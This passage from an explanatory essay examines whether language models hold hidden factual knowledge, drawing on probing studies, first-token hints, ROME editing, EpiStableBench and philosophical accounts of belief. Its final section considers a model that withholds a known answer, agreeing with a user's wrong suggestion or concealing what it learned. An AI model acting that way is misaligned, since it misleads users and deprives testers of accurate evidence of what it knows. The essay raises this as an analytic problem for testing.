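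For each question, the researchers generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. Because the wrong answers came from the model itself, they were harder to rank below the right one than randomly chosen names would have been. For 64% of questions, the model never produced the dataset's reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded every answer.

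### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Generation | Length-adjusted | Verification | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
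| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Each score ranks them like this:

| Pair | Generation | Length-adjusted | Verification | Probe |
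| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses above BMW | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo Buses above BMW Group | No | No | No (tie) | Yes |
| Volvo Buses above BMW engines | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo Buses above Stellantis | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo above BMW | No | No | No | Yes |
| Volvo above BMW Group | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Volvo above BMW engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo above Stellantis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
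| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

The probe ranked the answers perfectly but with low confidence. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, so a tester who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

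The example is also weak evidence that Gemma had the fact, because the question contains "Volvo". A rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but this one stayed because its full reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in the question.

### The size of the gap

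The probe had a higher average $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, it exceeded the best external score by 40% in relative terms. For example, if the best external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% gap would put the probe at 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

Verification gave the best external score in every case. The models could therefore recognise some correct answers they were unlikely to generate, as in the multiple-choice results from WikiProfile. Llama's gap was small largely because it was good at verification.

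The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but a study can test only a few. A better verification prompt might have narrowed the gap. Gekhman and colleagues also say they did not optimise the prompt that asked for answers, and that a carefully written one might have worked much better.

They also departed from their definition by using one wording per question. Sampling, grading and scoring 1,000 answers already took a lot of computation, and each paraphrase would have multiplied that. The 40% figure therefore compares hidden states with outputs under a single wording. If Gemma names Volvo under another wording, its knowledge is less hidden than the score suggests. But paraphrases could also lower the probe's score, so the gap could shrink or grow.

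### Answers ranked first but never generated

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For some of these, when the researchers added the reference answer to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The paper gives two figures for how often this happens. The introduction says 9% of questions. The results section says 7.2%, and counts only questions that meet three conditions:

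1. None of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct.
2. The model gave the reference answer a generation probability below 0.01.
3. The probe ranked every pair correctly.

The introduction does not mention the second condition, so 7.2% is probably a stricter count of the same phenomenon. However, the paper does not explain the difference, and chance in sampling can't account for it, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about a 0.004% chance ($0.99^{1000}$) of never appearing in 1,000 samples. If the second condition did remove the other 1.8% of questions, the calculated probability for those questions did not match how often the model gave the answer.

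The researchers also used the probe to choose answers, which shows how much of this knowledge is usable:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Probe's first choice among the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

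The probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 points when it had to choose from answers the models generated. Most of the potential gain required answers they did not generate. The last row also shows that the models often generated a correct answer that the probe failed to pick. The researchers suggest that some of these answers were lucky guesses.

### What else the probe might detect

A probe learns from labelled examples, while the three external scores get none. It might therefore learn what correct answers to such questions usually look like, which would let it rank plausible answers first without the model having the fact. It might even learn facts from its own training set. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions:

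- They removed test questions from the probe's training set. Since marriage works in both directions, they also made sure that a person in a training question was not the answer to a test question.
- They used wrong answers that the model had generated. Invented wrong answers are often improbable, so a probe could separate them from right ones by detecting what the model finds likely.
- They trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. Otherwise most correct answers would come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, and the probe could learn to tell the questions apart.
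- They compared only answers to the same question, so the probe could not score well just by detecting which questions were easy.

These precautions rule out some simple explanations. For example, the probe can't be ranking answers by how likely the model is to generate them, because it outperformed that ranking and picked out answers the model would almost never generate.

But the probe could also have learned to prefer neatly written names in the dataset's style. Every correct training answer matched the dataset's reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which often produces odd text. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand have that style too, so this preference would matter most for the answers the model never generated. A useful check would be to train a classifier on only the text of the questions and answers. If it ranked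 the answers nearly as well as the probe, the hidden states would not be needed to explain the result.

### Probes often fail on new material

A probe that detects whether a statement is true should still work when the topic or wording changes. But Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that how well a probe detects truth depends on the layer it is trained on. In layers 4 to 10 of the model examined, probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on similar ones but systematically labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Such a probe might detect whether "Oasis" and "the Boardwalk" are associated, regardless of what the sentence says about them. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so the failure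 in earlier layers does not show that the model lacks any internal sign of truth.

Probes can also fail when the task changes. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect errors worked on new data only when it required a similar skill. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports that probes generally failed on new tasks. According to a summary of the field in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), later tests found that even paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt probes.

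Other results are more favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well, including to question answering, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when statements were negated. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B worked across five types of truth but failed on lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together worked on each of them, so a poor result on new material may come from narrow training data.

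*Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four relations, so its results don't show whether the probe would work on others. Its claim of hidden knowledge could still hold if the signal existed only for relations such as authors and record labels, but narrow training makes it easier for a probe to rely on a cue specific to the dataset. Servedio and colleagues (2025) also object that many earlier studies used unrealistic synthetic statements. *Inside-Out* avoids this by testing real questions with answers that the models produced.

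### How much the outputs already reveal

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much apparent hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time.

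The model's output probabilities were nearly as informative. It gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and ranking conclusions by this lead was right 89% of the time. The model always said "yes" because the lead was positive in every case. When the researchers required a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe ranked conclusions only about one percentage point better than the output probabilities did.

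This criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. A tendency to say "yes" to everything raises the scores of correct and incorrect answers alike, and $K$ depends only on which is higher. The verification score ranks answers in the same order as the lead that Villuri and colleagues measured, so *Inside-Out* already made this comparison and still found a gap. But its verification prompt asked the model to answer A or B. In the logic task, asking for letters sometimes made larger models rank conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Asking for "yes" or "no" might have improved the verification score and narrowed the gap.

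Villuri and colleagues also tested how much of their probe's success came from plausibility. When they removed the premises, so that the model could not check the logic, the probe still ranked conclusions correctly 82% of the time. Its accuracy without the premises fell to 59% when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, compared with 92% when the premises were present. The probe therefore detected both plausibility and validity. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. These tasks were synthetic, but they show why a test of hidden knowledge needs a comparison based on the text alone.

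Other studies find that hidden states add information, but often less than the raw results suggest. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compared 14 models and found that controlling for the confidence of their outputs removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output-based signals improved error detection on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. These figures compare answers to different questions, so they cannot be subtracted from the 40% gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little across questions after controlling for difficulty but still help separate a right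 answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Whether the signal belongs to the model

Another check is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. If it predicts Llama's errors as well from Gemma's hidden states as from Llama's own, it may be detecting questions that are hard for every model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. Over the full sets of factual questions, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own for two of the three models. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so a sign that one model would answer correctly was usually a sign that another would too.

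The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics. Hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about which facts a particular model can recall. These probes could predict that Gemma would get the Volvo question wrong, but they could not identify Volvo as the right answer because they were not given any answers. Repeating the *Inside-Out* experiment with another model's hidden states would test the stronger claim.

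### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a different method that needs no probe. Hearing a word's first sound often helps people who can't quite remember it. Similarly, the researchers gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue by greedy decoding. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the hint would be the whole answer.

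The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, it corrected 40 to 50%, and this share did not fall as models grew larger. It also improved accuracy in all seven languages of another benchmark.

Several controls tested whether any opening would have helped:

| What the model received | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| First token of the correct answer | Rose in all 16 models |
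| Random token | Fell in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average |
| First token of a plausible wrong answer | Fell by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | Changed by less than 1 point in Llama 3.1 8B |

These controls show that the token has to be the right one, but the right token also gives information about the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer. In the Volvo question, if the first token of "Volvo Buses" is "Volvo", the hint is already an acceptable answer.

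To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two people or two places. They gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely outputs.

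Either token usually changed the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct token changed it for 74% of questions and the wrong token for 78%, so a changed answer alone is little evidence that the model has the fact. But the four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one in 60 to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose a model always continues more confidently from the correct token when it has the fact, and does so half the time when it doesn't. It would then have the fact for about 20 to 33% of these questions.

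That estimate may be too high, because two answers of the same type can differ in how well they suit the question. Asked about a French king, a model may complete "Lou" as "Louis" more confidently than it completes the start of an American singer's name, even if it doesn't know which king is correct. Matching answer types more finely weakened the preference only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, but it would not remove every such cue.

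The models could rarely find the right first character without help. Llama 3.1 8B generated 36 answers to each question, each beginning with a different letter or digit, then chose the answer to which it gave the highest probability. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of questions, but the chosen answer was correct for only 52.2%, compared with 50.0% for greedy decoding. When greedy decoding began with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the correct character than after a typical alternative in 82.7% of cases, but it was more confident after the correct character than after its own wrong choice in only 39.9%.

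### Hidden or only poorly prompted

*Inside-Out* uses "hidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that can be measured from a model's hidden states beyond what any score based on its outputs can measure. A first-token hint changes what the model generates, and the confidence test uses only its output probabilities, so both methods test outputs. An answer that appears after a hint is therefore not necessarily hidden knowledge in this sense.

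The model also gives many of these answers without a hint if it reasons step by step first. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 such responses for each question. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 was correct for 77% of the errors that the hint fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. One right answer in 16 may be a lucky guess, but the overlap suggests that many of the facts were hard to recall rather than hidden.

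Calling these failures poor prompting is also too simple, because a tester can supply the correct first token only if they already know the answer, and the general-purpose opening did not help. A user who asks an ordinary question cannot get the fact, even if one extra token would make the model produce it.

*Inside-Out* sampled direct answers under a single wording. Its strongest cases, in which the model never gave the answer that the probe ranked first, may include facts that the model would give with thinking or another wording. A tester could reword those questions, turn thinking on and then supply the first token of the answer. If rewording or thinking reliably produced the answer, the original prompt was the problem. If only supplying the first token worked, the model would still need help to begin the answer. The case for hidden knowledge would be strongest if none of these changes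 produced the answer and better output scores also failed to identify it, while a probe with good controls still ranked it first.

### Asking a model whether it knows

People with a word on the tip of their tongue often feel sure that they know it. If models could report something similar, a tester could simply ask. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and calculated a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

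$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

They then measured how well this score separated questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. The results ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the seven models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Teaching the models new facts raised their accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points but made six of the seven worse at judging whether they could answer a question. Qwen2.5-3B's score for this judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Some models became more likely to say they could not answer questions they would have got right, while larger Qwen models became more likely to claim they could answer questions they got wrong. A model's statement that it cannot answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a fact, especially after it has learned something new.

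The researchers also applied causal tracing to the yes-or-no judgement. The judgement recovered most strongly about two thirds of the way through the model, while earlier work had located factual recall at around one third. This suggests that the model's judgement of whether it can answer is partly separate from its recall of the answer.

The study bears only indirectly on stored answers, because it checked each judgement against the answer the model gave by greedy decoding. If a model stores a fact but can't recall it, the study counts "no" as the correct judgement. A test closer to the human experience would take questions that a model answers wrongly, ask the model whether it knows the answer, and check whether a "yes" predicts that it will answer correctly when given the first token.

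## When stable correct answers rest on the wrong basis

Models sometimes store answers that they do not give. Conversely, a model might answer every question about a fact correctly, however the tester words it, through a process that does not amount to knowing the fact.

### Block's lookup machine

The best-known example is a machine that the American philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. To make it, the builders would have to do the following:

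1. List every possible typed conversation that fits into an hour.
2. Keep the conversations in which one side's replies all make sense.
3. Store these on a tape.
4. Program the machine to find a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and to print the next reply from it.

The machine could discuss Oasis's first concert as well as any fan, but it only searches for matching text. The people who selected the conversations did all the thinking. Block concluded that the machine lacks intelligence, and therefore that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, a view he called psychologism.

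Block was arguing against behaviourist definitions, which equate intelligence with a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He also wanted to rebut a common defence of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Some functionalists say that if your best friend turned out to have a head full of tiny people working the controls, you should still regard your friend as intelligent, because internal differences that could never affect behaviour are irrelevant.

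Philosophers still disagree about the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example gives no reason to examine internal processes.

A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation runs to 500 words, with only ten sensible choices for each word. That makes $10^{500}$ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. This does not refute Block's claim about what intelligence is, because his argument only requires that we can conceive of the machine.

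When a test is short, a lookup table that answers it is small enough to build. For example, a table of 8,600 entries would answer every closed-book question in WikiProfile. Contrast pairs add few entries. Five wordings of the first-venue question for each of 20 bands need only 100.

A language model may acquire part of such a table if the test questions were in its training text. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also write text that does not appear in their training data. Even so, a model can score well on a benchmark because it was trained on the same questions or similar ones. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend testing models with new questions under carefully controlled conditions.

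If a tester rewords a question in a way that has never been published, the model cannot have memorised that exact question with its answer. But it can still answer correctly by matching the question to similar ones it has seen, and some sceptics think this is all language models do.

Nobody can work out from general principles where Oasis first played, so anyone who knows it must have memorised it or something that implies it. Memorising becomes a problem when the model has stored a separate reply for each question instead of one fact that it uses for many questions.

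### One cause behind many answers

Representational accounts of knowledge require an internal state that holds the information and helps produce the answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) develops such an account from the philosopher Martin Davies's work on tacit knowledge.

Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if the rule is written in its code or database. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and the sorting alone does not show which feature it uses. For tacit knowledge, Davies requires three things:

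- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs and outputs that follow a common pattern of meaning have a common cause inside the system.
- Inputs with similar meanings share an internal property that brings this cause into play.

Intervening on their internals can distinguish two networks that behave identically on a test. Suppose both correctly answer "Paris" to three questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first network relies on a single internal structure for all three answers, while the second has memorised each question with its answer. Changing the shared structure to point to Rome would change all three of the first network's answers, whereas changing one memorised pair in the second would change only one.

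Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He argued that because a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", the inputs share no internal property. Budding replies that the representations only need to be close together, and that language models do place words with similar meanings close together.

Budding's main evidence comes from ROME, the knowledge-editing method described earlier. If a fact has a common cause inside the model, editing that cause should change the answer under every wording and leave other facts alone. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,998 ROME edits. In GPT-2 XL, 99.4% of the edits worked on the original prompt, but only 73.7% of the answers to new paraphrases changed as intended. About 81% of the answers about neighbouring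 subjects stayed the same.

These measurements are an internal counterpart of the two-part test. Checking the paraphrases corresponds to the invariance test, and checking the neighbouring subjects to the sensitivity test. Both are necessary because a bad habit can also have a single cause. If a model names the Boardwalk for every Manchester band, editing that habit would change its answer about Oasis under every wording, but also its answer about the Smiths.

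The results fit Budding's account, though Budding calls the evidence preliminary. An edit that spreads to other wordings does not prove that the original answers had a common cause. Every question about the Eiffel Tower contains its name, and ROME attaches the new city to that name, so the edit might override several separately stored answers at once. Budding also notes a study in which edits worked about as well elsewhere in the model as where causal tracing had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact, or of how many copies it had.

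### Representations and dispositions

A shared cause is only one of the things a philosopher might require. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect five conditions from theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

| Condition on the internal state | Evidence they give |
| --- | --- |
| It carries information about the world | Probes can read features of the world from hidden states |
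| It affects what the system does | Editing hidden states changes the output |
| It supports ordinary patterns of reasoning | Some models generalise to situations they have never seen |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Colour words have similarity relations like those people perceive |
| It arose through some process of selection | Training keeps changes that reduce prediction errors |

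Several of their arguments rely on Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

The probes could have been accurate even if the model did not use a representation of the board, because the hidden states might have contained only the list of moves and the probes learned to work out the board from it. The researchers therefore edited the hidden states so that a square appeared to have a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that it used such a representation.

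Memorising whole games could not explain the Othello model's success either. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment the researchers trained the model without any of the games that began with one of them. The model did equally well on those games. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work suggesting that the model chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules, so it may represent the board but use that representation piecemeal.

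This kind of generalisation is harder to test for factual knowledge. Othello-GPT could work out new positions from the rules, but a model cannot work out where the Smiths first played from where Oasis did. The best available check is whether the model can use the same fact in new tasks, as in the tests of implications.

Even a good representation may not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have them inconclusive. They worry mainly that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, but this would make invariance tests hard to interpret. If two conversations gave different venues for Oasis, the tester would have found two agents that disagree, each of which could be consistent.

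Block's machine, by contrast, has all the verbal dispositions of someone who knows where Oasis first played, so a theory based only on such dispositions would have to credit it with the belief. A representational theory would not have to, because the machine takes each reply from a separate stored conversation, and no single internal state accounts for all its replies about Oasis.

### Altering one property inside the model

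Behavioural tests change the question and observe the answer, whereas a causal test keeps the question the same and changes the model's internal representation of one property. The answer should change if that property matters to it and stay the same otherwise.

Changing a model's internal representations can separate properties that questions cannot. Oasis are from Manchester, so a tester cannot ask about the real Oasis as a Liverpool band. In principle, an experimenter could alter only the model's representation of the city. If the model's answer then changed from the Boardwalk to a Liverpool club, the answer probably depended on where the band came from. If the answer stayed the same, the experimenter could replace the representation of Oasis with that of the Smiths. A change to the Ritz would then be evidence that the answer depended on the band.

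Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. (The first author is Adam Davies, not the philosopher Martin Davies.) Their method compares a model $M$ with an ideal model $G$ that uses only the relevant property. If $x$ is a question and $\mathrm{do}(z)$ means setting the internal properties to the values $z$, the model's competence is:

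$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[S\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z)),\; G(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\big)\right]$$

Here $S$ measures how similar the two sets of predictions are, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and interventions.

They tested small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 14 groups of fill-in-the-blank sentences from LAMA, each based on one relation between words. For example, the answer to "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" is "device", and the relevant relation is "is a". Other relations, such as "part of", should not affect the answer.

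For each relation, the researchers trained a probe to detect it in the model's last hidden layer. They then looked for a small change to the hidden state, at most 0.1 in any one number, that would alter the probe's classification. Finally, they had the model complete the sentence from the altered state and measured how much its top predictions changed.

BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. A model that changed its predictions after every intervention would score 1/14, or 0.071, because it would respond correctly to the relevant relation and wrongly to the other 13. Both models therefore partly distinguished relevant from irrelevant relations, but scored far below the ideal of 1.

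BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, with average scores of 0.3099 and 0.3094, but RoBERTa had lower competence on 12 of the 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues suggest that relying partly on irrelevant associations could explain why such models do well with some prompts and badly with others.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and the tasks concern relations between words more than particular facts. The interventions may also have damaged other information in the hidden states. The relations were not fully independent. Knowing that something is made of bark is a clue to what kind of thing it is, so a change after an intervention on an "irrelevant" relation is not always a mistake.

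### EpiStableBench

Another way to look for a wrong basis is to check whether a model's hidden states stay the same when a question is reworded. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark for this, EpiStableBench (October 2026). It has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems), and rewordings, format changes, added context and translations bring the total to 76,766 questions. The researchers tested 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

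They call their main measure latent state stability. For each item, they record the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model begins its answer. They average these states over all the versions of the same kind, such as all the translations. They then remove the shift that other items also show, since translating any question will change the hidden state in ways that have nothing to do with the particular fact. What remains is the drift specific to that item:

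$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad D = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{late layers}}\; \operatorname*{median}_{t}\; \frac{\lVert A_t(\bar v_t) - \bar v_0 \rVert}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar v_0$ is the hidden state for the original question, $\bar v_t$ is the average for versions of kind $t$, and $A_t$ is the correction for the shared shift. $\beta$ is the typical distance between two different items of the same type, such as two questions about native languages. If a hidden state drifts by this distance, $D$ is 1 and the stability score is 0.5. With no drift, the score is 1.

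To test whether stability matters, Shi and colleagues took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. They calculated stability from three kinds of change and measured accuracy under the fourth. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that accuracy was 83.8% for high-stability items and 66.3% for low-stability items. Accuracy was also higher for high-stability items in the other models and conditions they show.

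They also replaced the hidden state at the last token of an altered question with the one from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same type. In the layers just before the midpoint, the two replacements worked about equally well (38% and 36%).

The swap shows that late hidden states affect the answer, but not how the model reached it. By the last layers, the hidden state may already encode "the Boardwalk", in which case transplanting it would carry the answer over whether the model had recalled the fact or just tended to give that answer for Manchester bands.

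### Why unstable states do not mean ignorance

Even in the low-stability group, about two thirds of the answers were correct under a new condition. That would be hard to explain if unstable states meant that a model lacked the fact.

Many different hidden states can produce the same answer. A model gives "Boardwalk" as the next token whenever that token scores higher than every other, so the hidden state can move a long way without changing the answer. On facts, Qwen2.5-7B had an average stability of 0.407, which corresponds to a drift of about 1.5 times the typical distance between two different facts, but its accuracy across the altered questions was still 81.4%.

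Low stability and wrong answers may also share a cause. For example, if an obscure fact appears in only a few training contexts, the model's hidden states could be less consistent and its recall less reliable. Low stability would then predict errors without causing them. To check this, a tester could compare facts that are equally popular and equally easy to recall in the original wording.

Measuring latent state stability also adds little to predictions based on a model's outputs. Shi and colleagues tried to predict which correct answers would fail under a new condition, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, predictions based on outputs scored 0.7150, and adding stability raised this to 0.7169. A second measure, which compares the pattern of distances among all items of one type, brought the score to 0.7333. That measure gives every fact of the same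 type the same value, so it cannot show, for example, which of two bands' venues a model knows less well.

High stability does not prove that a model knows the answer. On mathematics problems, Gemma 3 1B had an average stability of 0.684 but answered only 2.2% correctly. Qwen2.5-32B was less stable, at 0.565, yet answered 75.6% correctly. Shi and colleagues say that a model can have a stable representation of a false answer, and they recommend reporting stability alongside accuracy.

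The score also might not reveal a habit, such as naming the Boardwalk for every Manchester band, because the hidden states that produce a habit could be very stable too.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that examining models' internal states may eventually settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers have complete access to those states. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers also need to know what a state does across many situations before they can say what it is.

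A probe's results can depend on the labels researchers choose. Probes of Othello-GPT gave very different results when researchers labelled squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The same problem could affect a probe for truth. If every true statement in its training data is also widely believed, the probe may detect what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

States with different roles can also look alike. Friedman and Duede borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a statement and accepting it. A person who accepts a statement treats it as good enough to act on, without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance can change with what is at stake.

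Whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it, its internal state could carry information, fit with other states and influence the output. A probe that finds such a state would therefore not distinguish belief from acceptance. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does.

Friedman and Duede compare this with research on animals. Biologists first observe birds flying, and can then ask what feathers contribute. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Similarly, neuroscientists studying weakly electric fish at first used signals that covered the fish's whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce more localised signals. When they tried those, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

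For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the model's training or instructions, and studying how behaviour changes. They want internal methods to test hypotheses that come from behaviour.

The experiments described above support a modest version of this argument. In ROME editing, the competence score and the hidden-state swaps, the evidence that an internal state mattered was a change in the model's output. Shi and colleagues justified their stability measure partly by showing that it predicted correct answers. But behavioural evidence sometimes needs internal evidence to support it, because two systems can give the same answers to every question in a test for different reasons.

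When an internal result casts doubt on a correct answer, the tester should look for a question that the suspected process would get wrong. Suppose that altering the representation of the city in a model's hidden state changes its answer about Oasis. The tester can ask about other Manchester bands, including obscure ones. If the model keeps naming the Boardwalk, the suspicion that it answers from the city rather than the band was right. If it names the correct club for each band, the intervention may have damaged more than the city's representation, or the model may use the city only as an additional cue.

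## When a model withholds or abandons an answer it has

The tests described so far assume that a model is trying to answer correctly. If it is instead trying to agree with the user or conceal what it has learned, a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. Philosophers raised the same problem about people as an objection to analytical behaviourism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the theory that the idea of a mental state is the idea of a disposition to behave in certain ways.

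### Answers depend on aims as well as beliefs

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm and the British philosopher Peter Geach both objected that neither a belief nor a desire can be defined by behaviour alone, because what each one leads a person to do depends on the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example that believing it might rain will dispose you to carry an umbrella only if you want to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry will do so only if you believe it might rain.

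Chisholm argues in *Perceiving* that we can't define belief even by what people say, because we need to refer to their beliefs to explain what their words mean. Suppose we define "Hund" for Karl, a German speaker, as whatever makes him say yes when someone asks "Hund?". If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes, the fox counts as a "Hund". We could avoid this by saying that the word covers whatever Karl believes to be a dog, but then defining his beliefs by what he says would be circular.

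A model's answers depend on its aims in the same way. Suppose a user mentions a club while asking where Oasis first played:

| Does the model have the fact? | What it is trying to do | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Answer correctly | The Boardwalk |
| Yes | Agree with a user who suggests the Haçienda | The Haçienda |
| No | Answer correctly | A guess, or "I don't know" |
| No | Agree with a user who suggests the Boardwalk | The Boardwalk |

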